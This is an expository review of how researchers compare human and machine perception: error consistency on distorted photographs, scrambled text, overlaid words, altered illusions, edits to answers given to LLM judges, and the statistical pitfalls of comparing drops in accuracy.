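Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency: how far two perceivers are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It starts from the observed agreement, the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. Some of this is chance. If perceivers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ make unrelated errors, one would expect an agreement of

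expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, as a share of the most there could be. Statisticians call the result Cohen's kappa, or κ:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 1 means the two succeed and fail on exactly the same items. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative κ means they overlap less.

Suppose a person and a model each classify 80 of 100 photographs correctly. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

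| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 64 | 4 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Largely shared errors | 76 | 16 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

When a person and a model are equally accurate, a κ of 0.75 is the value expected if the model copied the person's success or failure on three quarters of the photographs and was right or wrong independently on the rest (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*).

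Raw agreement can be misleading when both perceivers are accurate. Two perceivers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of items, even if they share no errors.

A high κ doesn't prove that two perceivers use the same cues, since some photographs may be hard whichever cue a perceiver uses. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to sorting programs, which can produce identical lists by different steps. They treat a κ of zero as stronger evidence of different strategies than a high κ is of the same strategy, because perceivers with the same strategy should share errors. That inference is reasonable as long as the errors aren't mostly random lapses and the two perceivers are about equally accurate.

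### The shared human data

Most of this research relies on two collections of human answers from the same laboratory. The first, from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), contains 82,880 trials. As with the cat-and-elephant hybrids, people saw each picture briefly and chose from 16 categories. The experiments used twelve kinds of distortion, including noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and false colours, most at several strengths.

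In the first collection, different people saw different photographs, so the data can't show whether two people fail on the same ones. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) therefore repeated the twelve experiments, showing the same photographs to several people. They also added sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, restyled photographs and the hybrids. The second collection has 85,120 trials from 90 people, usually with four or more people per distortion.

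### Early comparisons and the limit set by accuracy

The 2020 study used the hybrids and counted the shape as the right answer. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, while ResNet-50 and people had 0.068. CORnet-S has feedback connections and was designed to resemble the brain's visual system, but its κ with people was no higher, at 0.066. The two networks had a κ of 0.711 with each other. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

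The comparison between people and networks is weaker than it looks, because κ can't be high when two accuracies are far apart. If a person is right 78% of the time and a network 18%, they must disagree on at least 60% of the pictures. In general, observed agreement can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. The study's published accuracies give these approximate limits for ResNet-50 and a person of average accuracy:

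| Pictures | Average person | ResNet-50 | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

The κ of 0.068 on hybrids was more than half the maximum that the accuracies allowed, and on line drawings a value near zero was almost guaranteed. These scores mostly reflect the network's much lower accuracy, so they are weak evidence of whether its errors would resemble people's if it were as accurate as they were. The agreement between networks doesn't have this problem, since their accuracies were similar.

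By 2021, the best of 52 models roughly matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the distortions. Geirhos and colleagues found that on twelve of the 17 sets of pictures, the gap in error consistency remained large, and more accurate models were no closer to people. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, hybrids and blurred photographs), people were still more accurate, and models that came closer to human accuracy also made more human-like errors. This link is probably partly arithmetic, because the highest possible κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people.

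A network's training pictures seemed to affect its errors more than its design did. On line drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were trained on the same photographs, had a κ of 0.68. Two copies of ResNet-50, one of them trained on restyled photographs, had a κ of only 0.10. On silhouettes, the gap was much smaller, with a κ of 0.71 for the first pair and 0.67 for the second.

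Models trained on billions of web images have probably seen many blurred and noisy photographs, so these distortions no longer test how models cope with something new. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues invented six stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures and another that covers it with stickers. Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials with two and a half seconds to look at each picture, so the very short viewing times of the earlier experiments can't explain their errors. The best models matched the best person on three of the distortions and far outperformed that person on the other three.

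Error consistency (κ) between models and people still ranged only from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues infer that the models have become better without becoming more human-like. They may well be right, but the limit on κ also applies when the model is more accurate than the person. For a person with 60% accuracy and a model with 90%, κ can't exceed 0.29, even if the model fails only on photographs that the person also gets wrong.

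### Following errors as the distortion grows

A single score for each distortion mixes pictures that are barely altered with pictures that nobody can recognise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) separated the pictures by how hard people found them. Using 14 of the 17 sets, they measured how far each strength of each distortion lowered human accuracy, relative to the normal spread of accuracy on undistorted pictures. This put blur, noise and the other distortions on one scale. The results fell into four groups: hardly harder than undistorted pictures, moderately distorted, severely distorted and unrecognisable. They left out the unrecognisable pictures when they ranked models, because people were only guessing at those.

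They then compared 31 models with people using two measures, error consistency and misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement is how often two perceivers give the same wrong answer on pictures they both got wrong, again corrected for chance. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a model calls it a bottle, that counts as agreement under error consistency but not under misclassification agreement.

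People agreed with one another more than with almost any model, and no model came close to the human benchmark overall. The order of the models depended on the severity of the distortion:

- Vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP were the most consistently human-like across both moderate and severe distortion.
- Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 were closer to people than vision transformers under moderate distortion.
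- Under severe distortion, transformers were about as close as the vision-language models, and convolutional networks were well behind.

People and models differed especially clearly under severe blur. People were often more accurate, and they agreed on wrong answers with one another much more than with models. Convolutional networks had almost no error consistency with people under severe blur or severe noise, but vision-language models had exceptionally high error consistency with people under blur. Transformers did comparatively well on eidolons, distortions that shift parts of the picture locally.

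Low contrast produced a different pattern. Even when the pictures were very faint, people strongly agreed on which ones they could recognise, but they hardly agreed on what the others showed. A faint picture may contain too little to suggest any particular wrong answer, whereas a blurred one can look like something else.

Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal in ranking to the features each type of network uses. Convolutional networks may depend more on fine texture, which severe distortion destroys. But some of the reversal could come from the limit on κ, since a difference in accuracy between a model and people lowers the highest κ they can reach. Transformers were often more accurate than people under moderate distortion, and convolutional networks were much less accurate than people under some severe distortions. Comparing models and people at similar accuracy would help separate these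 explanations. The families also differ in their training, since most of the convolutional networks and transformers learned from ImageNet and the vision-language models learned from far larger collections. The researchers acknowledge they can't tell how much of the difference comes from design.

### Which wrong answers people and models give

Confusions can also be lopsided. A perceiver might mistake 10% of cats for dogs but only 2% of dogs for cats, a difference of 8 percentage points. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured such differences for all 120 pairs of the 16 categories. They could use the 2018 collection because this comparison needs only the overall pattern of answers, not answers to the same photographs.

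| | Pairs with lopsided confusions | Average difference in those pairs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 4.2 |
| All networks | 54% | 14.1 |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 50% | 3.0 |
| Networks trained on several kinds of noise | 58% | 2.5 |

In many pairs of categories, people mistook one for the other slightly more often than the reverse. Networks showed this asymmetry in fewer pairs, but it was much stronger. Their errors were concentrated in a few categories, which changed with the distortion. The 2018 study had already found an extreme case in which ResNet-152 called almost everything a bottle under strong noise but favoured dogs and birds under another distortion. People spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

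The difference in the second column is more convincing than the one in the first. A pair counts as lopsided if its two rates differ at all, so the first column depends on how many answers and errors there are. Combining several people's answers increases the human figure, as Caglar and colleagues acknowledge. The differences were also smaller for people analyzed individually, whose averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.3 points, compared with 12.1 to 15.4 for ordinary networks and most of those trained on distorted pictures.

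Training on a single distortion or on several kinds of noise brought the networks' overall lopsidedness into the human range. But their lopsidedness came from weak differences in relatively few pairs, unlike people's. These networks were also more accurate than people, and fewer errors would tend to lower both figures.

The researchers repeated the analysis with 15 newer models and the 2021 collection. The models that rank as most human-like on error consistency, including CLIP, had lopsided confusions in 50% of pairs, compared with 92% for people. The human figure is higher than in the table because the researchers combined answers across the strengths of each distortion. A model can therefore be relatively human-like in which photographs it gets wrong and still give a different pattern of wrong answers.

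In a companion paper, *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026), Caglar and colleagues use confusions to estimate how abruptly a perceiver's judgments deteriorate as it retains less information about the picture. CLIP's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but its judgments deteriorated more abruptly by this estimate. Vision transformers as a group were indistinguishable from people on this measure, although they were among the least human-like in how many pairs had lopsided confusions. These estimates rest on a theoretical model of efficient perception, so they are less direct than counting errors. Still, the conflicting results for transformers make it hard to say which type of model is most human-like.

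### How uncertain κ is

Most of the information in κ comes from errors, and accurate perceivers make few. If two perceivers are each right on 95 of 100 photographs, κ is −0.05 when they share no errors and 0.16 when they share one. Each additional shared error raises κ by 0.21, compared with 0.06 if both were right on 80. If only one of them makes no errors, κ is zero, and if neither makes any, it is undefined.

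In the deepfake study, the recruited crowd and the detector shared about as many errors on the 50 videos as expected by chance (κ = −0.05, if undecided answers count as wrong). But a rough 95% interval around that κ is about 0.55 wide, so the two could have had a modest tendency to fail on the same videos.

To measure this uncertainty, Klein and colleagues drew random samples from the recorded answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculated κ for each. They also simulated experiments of different sizes. With 400 trials, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly the gap between people and models in the 2021 study. That study's overall scores are more precise because they average over many conditions. The reanalysis still found that people agree more with one another than with models.

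Many of the differences between models did not hold up, because each model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models partly by error consistency, Klein and colleagues estimate that any of the top ten could rank second. They recommend testing each person or model on at least 1,000 trials, with pictures difficult enough to keep accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%.

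## Scrambled text, altered illusions and edited answers given to language models

Most of the models in the photograph experiments could only name objects. People now use language models for much of their judging, including marking answers, checking documents and, with vision-language models, interpreting pictures. Experimenters can alter these models' inputs too, for example by shuffling the letters in a text or changing a well-known picture so that the usual answer becomes wrong.

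Shuffled letters slow people down, but GPT-4 could restore almost all of a shuffled text as early as 2023. When words in pictures were cut up or overlapped, people read all of them, but the leading models of 2025 read very few. Several models from that year also kept giving the textbook answer to visual illusions after researchers had altered the images to make that answer wrong.

### How people read jumbled words

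A popular internet message claims that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last stay in place. It credits Cambridge University research that never happened. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tested the idea by tracking the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. The researchers swapped neighbouring letters in every content word longer than four letters, about 40% of all words.

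| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered comprehension questions accurately, though half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, young and older adults also did well, averaging 96% on comprehension, but they read more slowly when letters had been moved. Hahn, Keller and colleagues (2019), in *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty*, found that comprehension stayed high even when half of all words contained errors.

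People read more slowly when letters are scrambled, which shows that they use the order of letters even though their comprehension doesn't drop. A perceiver can make up for a damaged cue by working longer, so someone who measures only accuracy might wrongly conclude that the perceiver ignores the cue.

Swapping two neighbouring letters is also a mild change. Rayner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that replaced letters instead of moving them. Reading time doubled when the replacements looked like the original letters and were inside the word ("pncblem"), and quadrupled when they looked different and were at the beginning ("fyoblem"). Comprehension suffered in all but the mildest condition. Rayner and colleagues conclude that readers need the actual letters of a word and can't rely on context alone.

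### How language models recover scrambled words

A language model normally receives text as numerical codes for tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, rather than as individual letters. Shuffling the letters of a familiar word replaces its usual token with several odd fragments, so one might expect shuffling to disrupt the model a great deal.

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, asked models to restore 418 scrambled passages from recent news. They counted the single-letter corrections needed to turn a text back into the original, before and after the model had worked on it:

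recovery rate = 1 − (corrections needed after / corrections needed before)

GPT-4's recovery rate was above 95% even when the researchers shuffled all the letters of every word. The other models did much worse when the shuffling included the first and last letters. On mathematical word problems, fully scrambling the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

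Cao and colleagues describe fully scrambled text as a serious challenge for people, but they didn't test human readers. They are probably right, since moving just the first two letters of a word slows readers by a third. Without human scores on the same passages, the size of the gap between people and GPT-4 is unknown.

GPT-4 may have succeeded partly because few words share the same letters. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted the words in the British National Corpus that become indistinguishable when their letters are scrambled, such as "form" and "from". These made up 0.12% of the distinct words when the first and last letters stayed fixed, and 1.27% when all letters could move.

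These percentages understate the problem because they count each distinct word once, and the ambiguous words include common ones such as "with" and "how". Multiplying the number of ambiguous words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences when the outer letters stay fixed and about 36 million when all letters can move. The corpus has roughly 100 million words, so over a third of the words in a fully scrambled text are ambiguous in principle.

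Context usually resolves the ambiguity. BERT, an older language model, used the rest of the sentence to choose the right word about 97% of the time in both conditions. But the rest of the sentence was intact, which it wouldn't be in a scrambled text. Some of the choices were also easy without context, since "with" is far more common than "whit".

In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a model's internal representation of a scrambled word matched that of the intact word, with 1 as a perfect match. They tested Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B. The match was nearly perfect by the last layer when they shuffled a quarter of the inner letters, but it reached only about 0.5 when they shuffled all of them. Hiding the rest of the sentence made very little difference.

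The researchers conclude that these models rely on the form of the word, while people shift flexibly between form and context. The study had no human participants, so the claim about people comes from earlier reading research. Every scrambled word had at least ten letters and kept its first and last letters in place. Few words that long share all their letters with another, so the models had little need for context. Short ambiguous words such as "form" and "from" would have been a better test of whether the models use it.

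Moderate disruption can hurt a model's performance more than heavy disruption. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) tested eight model variants on finding lines that experimenters had removed from a document or added to it. The experimenters also inserted spaces inside words at eleven rates, from none to a space after every letter. The models did worst at intermediate rates. The proposed explanation is that models process nearly normal text word by word and heavily broken text letter by letter, and do badly in between. A test at a single rate could therefore make a model look robust or fragile, depending on the rate.

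In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), Qwen3-30B rewrote corrupted maths problems as clean text while solving them, but at the highest rates of typing errors, models could no longer work out the words. A typing error may replace or delete a letter, whereas shuffling keeps every letter of a word. People also find words with replaced letters much harder to read than words with moved letters.

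### Words that people could read and models couldn't

In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed people and vision-language models pictures of the same damaged words. For Chinese, they cut up the characters of 100 four-character idioms and joined pieces of different characters. For English, they split 100 eight-letter words in half and printed the halves on top of each other in red and green. "Hardware", for example, became a red "hard" overlapping a green "ware".

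The ten human participants, native speakers of the language they were tested in, read everything correctly. The best model on the idioms was Claude Opus 4.1, which got 5.2% exactly right when given detailed instructions. GPT-5 did best on the English words, at about 20%. The other models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-7B.

The models fail on the overlaid pictures, while people succeed. This is compatible with GPT-4's success on shuffled letters, because the two alterations interfere with different steps. A model that receives shuffled text as characters still gets every letter and only has to find the right order. In the overlaid pictures, the letters are in order but hard to separate. Together, the results look like a double dissociation, but they come from different models and tasks, and people took only one of the tests.

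The gap may also be somewhat smaller than the scores suggest. The researchers designed the pictures to stay legible to people, which can exaggerate a human advantage, as with the minimal fragments. In their more detailed instruction for the English words, they told models that the halves were "diagonally fused", which doesn't describe one word printed over another. They also told models to answer without thinking. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a difference of 80 points.

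Zhang and colleagues argue that the models lack a structural understanding of how writing is composed, and that making them larger may not be enough to fix this. A simpler explanation, which the experiment doesn't rule out, is that the models had hardly ever seen such pictures. Training a model on some of them and testing it on others would help distinguish the two explanations, as retraining did with the blurred mammograms. Models can also read some kinds of damaged writing. In the test of hidden figures, the best model read partly covered text more accurately than people did.

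The researchers add that words which were hard for the models were no harder for people. But people's perfect scores can't show whether they found some words harder than others, and some words may have taken them longer. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) sets out a more informative design for scrambled four-part expressions. People and models get the same expressions and the same scoring rule, and the experimenters also record how long people take and how confident they are.

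### Illusions with the textbook answer made false

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outward and the other inward. Many vision-language models correctly answer that the lines are equal. They may have compared the lines, or recognised a famous picture and recalled the textbook answer.

To separate these explanations, Sun, Li and colleagues (*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, 2026) altered 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation. In the altered Müller-Lyer pictures, the lines actually differ in length, so a model that compares them should change its answer. Most of the tests described so far instead left the correct answer unchanged, so a perceiver did well by keeping the same answer.

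The researchers also made a control version of each picture without the part that causes the illusion, such as the arrowheads. This gave four conditions, because the original and altered pictures each came with and without the illusion pattern. They asked every question in two opposite forms, such as whether the lines were the same and whether they were different, and counted a picture as correct only if the model answered both correctly. The table shows six of the 15 models.

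| Accuracy | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.7% | 26.2% | 89.0% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7% | 23.1% | 89.0% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 46.2% | 47.4% | 55.9% | 66.1% |

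GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano average almost the same over the two illusion columns, 48% and 47%, but GPT-5 got nearly all the originals right and nearly all the altered pictures wrong. Averaging hides this difference, as it does for the two kinds of breast lesion.

Memory doesn't explain the whole fall from the first column to the second. In nearly every original, the correct answer is that two things are equal or that lines are straight or parallel. A model that always gave such answers would score close to 100% on the originals and close to zero on the altered pictures, even if it had never come across an illusion. The controls show that GPT-5 has some tendency to answer this way, since it missed about half of the real differences when no illusion pattern was present.

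Comparing the two altered columns avoids much of this problem, because both include the real difference and only one adds the illusion pattern. GPT-5's accuracy was 48 points lower with the pattern. Recall explains this drop better than the possibility that the arrowheads made unequal lines look equal to GPT-5, as they do to people. A model that saw the illusion should also have called the original lines unequal, and GPT-5 rarely did.

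### How people compare, and how much depends on the illusion

Sun and colleagues altered the pictures at ten strengths and marked the strength at which people noticed the change about 95% of the time. Many models kept giving the original answer well beyond that point, and GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions was between 0% and 5% at every strength.

The paper doesn't give the number of human observers or their scores on the questions that the models answered. GPT-5's accuracy on the control pictures reportedly fell from 70% to 25% as the alteration grew, which is puzzling because a larger difference should be easier to see. People could almost certainly see many of the changes that the models missed, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

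To summarise how far each model relied on memory, the researchers divided its drop on the illusions by its drop on the controls:

R = (original illusion − altered illusion) / (original control − altered control)

The paper interprets GPT-5's R of 1.97 as a sign that memory overrides vision, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's R of 1.01 as a sign that the two compete. But R depends on how well a model does on the originals, and a model that scores low on those can't drop much further. R also averages over illusions that affect the same model very differently.

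On altered Müller-Lyer pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 94% of the time without the arrowheads and 1% of the time with them. GPT-5 dropped from 55% without them to 1% with them, while Qwen3-VL-235B rose from 32% to 99%. But Qwen3-VL-235B got none of the altered Ebbinghaus pictures right. In those pictures, rings of large or small circles surround the two circles to be compared.

The researchers also showed models illusion pictures from which the lines or circles to be compared had been removed. When only the arrowheads were left, GPT-5 always gave the textbook answer that the lines were equal in length. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because equally spaced arrowheads do suggest lines of equal length. Its answer to the Ebbinghaus picture is harder to justify, because it said that the two orange circles were the same size when the picture contained only the surrounding rings.

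### What GPT-5 could do when told to look

In another test, the researchers told models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by what was visible. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on the size illusions.

| | Usual instructions | Told to judge by sight |
|---|---|---|
| Original illusion | 98% | 14% |
| Altered illusion | 2% | 66% |
| Original control | 100% | 100% |
| Altered control | 60% | 65% |

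With the new instruction, GPT-5 did as well on altered pictures with the illusion pattern as on those without it. GPT-5 could therefore have used the difference in size all along, but it hardly did when it recognised an illusion.

The collapse in GPT-5's score on the original illusions is harder to explain. Sun and colleagues describe an all-or-nothing switch from memory to vision, but if GPT-5 had seen the lines accurately, it should have judged them equal, as it did in the controls. It may have started to see the illusion roughly as people do. Or it may have become more likely to answer "different" whenever it recognised an illusion, though if it had always done so, it would have scored close to 100% on the altered pictures.

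A shift toward one answer might also explain why visual aids had mixed effects. When the researchers drew grids or alignment marks on the pictures, 13 of the 15 models did better on the original size illusions, and the same 13 did worse on the altered ones. This would happen if the marks merely made the models more likely to say "equal", whereas marks that helped them see should have improved both scores.

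All 15 models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently, but results from the previous generation give no reason to expect steady improvement. GPT-4o scored 70% on the original size illusions and 21% on the altered pictures, so GPT-5 did better on the originals but worse on the altered pictures.

### Editing the answers that a model judges

Language models also act as judges of text, for instance by choosing the better of two answers to a question. An experimenter can find out what such a judge relies on by changing one property of an answer and keeping the rest fixed. The edit might add padding, bullet points, a factual error or the name of a famous professor who supposedly agrees. People rate the same pairs, and the experimenter calculates for each side

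shift = share choosing the answer after the edit − share choosing it before

A judge and a group of people can agree on nearly all unedited answers and still respond very differently when the answers are edited. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer and people always prefer the more accurate one. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 90 of 100 pairs, they agree 90% of the time. If an experimenter then pads the less accurate answer in every pair until it is the longer one, the judge chooses it every time and agreement falls to zero. Real judges and raters probably weigh several properties at once, so the change would be less extreme, but the high initial agreement would give little indication of its size.

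Whether a changed verdict is a fault depends on the edit. Padding shouldn't change the verdict, but a serious factual error should. A judge that gives the same verdict after such an error has missed it, much as GPT-5 missed the altered lines. Adding a professor's name is less clear-cut, because an expert's agreement, if genuine, can be a sensible reason to trust an answer.

It is also hard to change only one property of a text. A person may see bullet points as a formatted list while the model receives asterisks and line breaks, so the two don't get quite the same edit. Making an answer longer usually also adds content. A useful control is to reword the answer without changing its length, layout or claims, which shows how much verdicts change after any edit at all.

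Small experiments will often be inconclusive. With 100 pairs and one verdict per pair, the difference between the judge's shift and people's has a standard error of up to about 10 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points could easily be chance. When the judge and people see the same pairs, a matched analysis usually reduces this error, as it might have with the deepfake detector.

The judge also has to be consistent enough that changes in its verdicts can be attributed to the edit. Asking opposite questions, as in the illusion study, is one way to check this, and swapping the order of the answers is another when the judge compares pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same reply to opposite questions 47% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5. If a judge's verdicts depend that much on the wording, an experimenter who asks only once may mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the edit.

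## What the cases share and what a difference in drops can prove

The eight groups of studies described so far support conclusions of very different strength.

| Perturbation | Who dropped | Same items for people and models? | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake videos inverted, split or with eyes covered | People on all three, the detector measurably only on inverted videos | Yes | The changes hinder people, but a difference from the detector isn't established |
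| Edited photographs with the original background restored | Both, and most leading detectors far more | Same kinds of picture | Those detectors relied mainly on the redrawn background, and people much less |
| Faces inverted or altered | Both | Only in some studies | Training on upright faces can cause an inversion effect, which needn't mean a human-like mechanism |
| Objects with texture or shape disrupted | Both, and older networks more | Yes | Older networks rely on overall shape less than people do, but not on texture alone |
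| Objects cropped or partly hidden | Both | Only in some studies | People and networks depend on partly different details |
| Medical scans filtered | Both on tiny specks, mainly networks on soft-tissue lesions | Yes for mammograms, no for X-rays | Ordinary networks need fine detail in soft-tissue lesions that radiologists seem able to do without |
| Photographs blurred, faded or made noisy | Both | Yes, in the later collection | People share more errors with one another than with most models |
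| Text scrambled, illusions altered | People slowed down on scrambled text, and models failed on overlaid words and altered illusions | Only for the damaged words | Some 2025 models missed what people could read, or gave a remembered answer |

Makino and colleagues state the reasoning behind many of these comparisons. If people and machines differ in their sensitivity to a perturbation, "it implies that they are using different features". That can be a good inference, but it can go wrong at several points. The first is that the sensitivities may not differ at all.

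### Testing the difference between two drops

Two drops don't necessarily differ just because only one is statistically significant, though researchers sometimes conclude that they do. Suppose blur lowers people's accuracy by 6 percentage points and a model's by 4, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only people's drop is significant, but the 2-point gap between the drops has a standard error of about 3.5, so it could easily be due to chance, as could the gaps in the deepfake study.

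This mistake is common. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 in which researchers might have been tempted to make it. In 78 of these, the researchers correctly tested the difference, and in 79 they made the error at least once. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have been significant in about a third of the 79, so not all the conclusions were wrong. They also suspect that some researchers compare significance levels because the direct test wasn't significant.

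The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as evidence that the drops are equal. In the blur example, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 5 points in one direction to 9 in the other. To show that an alteration has little effect on a model, a study must estimate the drop precisely enough to rule out any that would matter.

If people and the model judge the same items, a matched test is usually more precise. For each item i, the researcher calculates

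Dᵢ = people's drop on item i − model's drop on item i

and tests whether the average of D differs from zero. If D has a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 4.2 points with 50 items and 1.5 with 400. A full analysis also has to allow for variation between people. Readers usually can't do the matched test from a graph, because, as Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out, ordinary error bars ignore the correlation between repeated measurements.

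### Percentage points, log-odds and other scales

Which of two drops in accuracy is larger can depend on the scale used to compare them, even when both are measured precisely. Suppose a perturbation lowers a person's accuracy from 95% to 85% and a model's from 70% to 58% on a task with two possible answers.

| Measure of the drop | Person | Model | Larger drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 12 | Model |
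| Log-odds | 1.21 | 0.52 | Person |
| Share of the margin over guessing | 22% | 60% | Model |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The person starts with 19 right answers for every wrong one and ends with fewer than 6. The person's errors triple, while the model's rise by 40%. Percentage points don't show this because a score near the top of the scale includes few errors to begin with.

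None of these measures is correct by default. Loftus (1978) argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that the probability of a response matters only because it reflects something underneath it, such as the strength of a memory. Claiming that one drop is larger than another therefore requires assuming how the score relates to that underlying quantity. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* calls an interaction removable if it appears or disappears with the choice of scale, which is a particular risk when scores are near the top or bottom of their range.

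Some drops are larger than others on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. When researchers restored the original background of edited photographs, the share that the detector Corvi2023 flagged fell from 89% to 11%, while the share that people flagged fell from 64% to 56%. The human range lies entirely within the detector's, so the detector's drop is larger on any such scale. In the invented example, the ranges 95–85 and 70–58 don't overlap, so which drop is larger depends on the scale.

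This rule assumes that a given score means the same for both perceivers. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) drop that assumption too in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*. They use state-trace analysis, which plots scores on one task against scores on another, with one point for each experimental condition. If a single underlying quantity determines the scores on both tasks, and neither score falls as that quantity grows, the points should lie on a curve that never turns down.

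They applied this to experiments that psychologists had cited as evidence for two kinds of reasoning, one intuitive and one reflective. In one experiment, the points fell close to a single rising curve, even though time pressure had seemed to strengthen the influence of people's beliefs on their judgments and weaken the influence of logic. Most of the papers hadn't reported how much scores varied between participants, so they had to assume a value. Of 16 tests, at most six gave significant evidence for more than one underlying quantity when they assumed little variation, and none did when they assumed a more typical amount. The original evidence was therefore weaker than it looked, but there could still be more than one kind of reasoning, since a test with few conditions and noisy scores can easily miss a second underlying quantity.

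The same plot could compare people with a model, with human accuracy on one axis, the model's accuracy on the other, and a point for each perturbation. If the perturbations differ only in severity, the model's accuracy should rise with human accuracy. If people are less accurate on blur than on noise and the model is less accurate on noise than on blur, the points will break that pattern, and stretching either axis can't restore it.

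### Strange inputs and side effects

A real difference in drops may still come from unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the intended cue. Retraining, as with the mammograms, helps test this but produces a different model. To study the original model, a researcher can instead use a control that is equally unfamiliar but leaves the cue intact. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Drop (percentage points) | Person | Model |
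|---|---|---|
| Alteration that removes the cue | 12 | 12 |
| Equally strange control | 4 | 11 |
| Difference | 8 | 1 |

The raw drops are equal, but most of the person's drop comes from the cue and nearly all of the model's comes from strangeness. The subtraction depends on the scale, like any comparison of drops. It also requires a control that is as strange to each perceiver as the alteration is, which is hard to arrange if the model's training already included similar alterations.

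Davies explains that neuropsychologists usually assume that brain damage can impair or remove parts of the mind but can't add new ones. Altering a picture or an answer, however, often does add something. A black bar has edges, a shuffled picture has seams, and a padded answer may contain new claims. Any of these additions can cause a drop. Davies also notes that patients sometimes reach normal scores by using their intact abilities to work around the damage, much as a perceiver can switch to a backup cue.

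Psychologists call it selective influence when a manipulation affects only one process. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, wrote that most if not all psychologists would by then reject the general assumption that manipulations work this way. Perturbations of pictures and text are unlikely to be more selective. A practical remedy is to disrupt the same cue in several ways. Silhouettes, line drawings and smoothing all remove texture, but they have different side effects. If all three reduce a model's performance more than people's, the loss of texture is a better explanation than any one side effect.

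### Performance and competence

A perceiver may also fail a test for reasons unrelated to what it knows. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone takes this argument from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know something about gravity but lack the motor control to act on it.

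A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered its grammar, which makes a real difference in linguistic ability between chimpanzees and people more likely.

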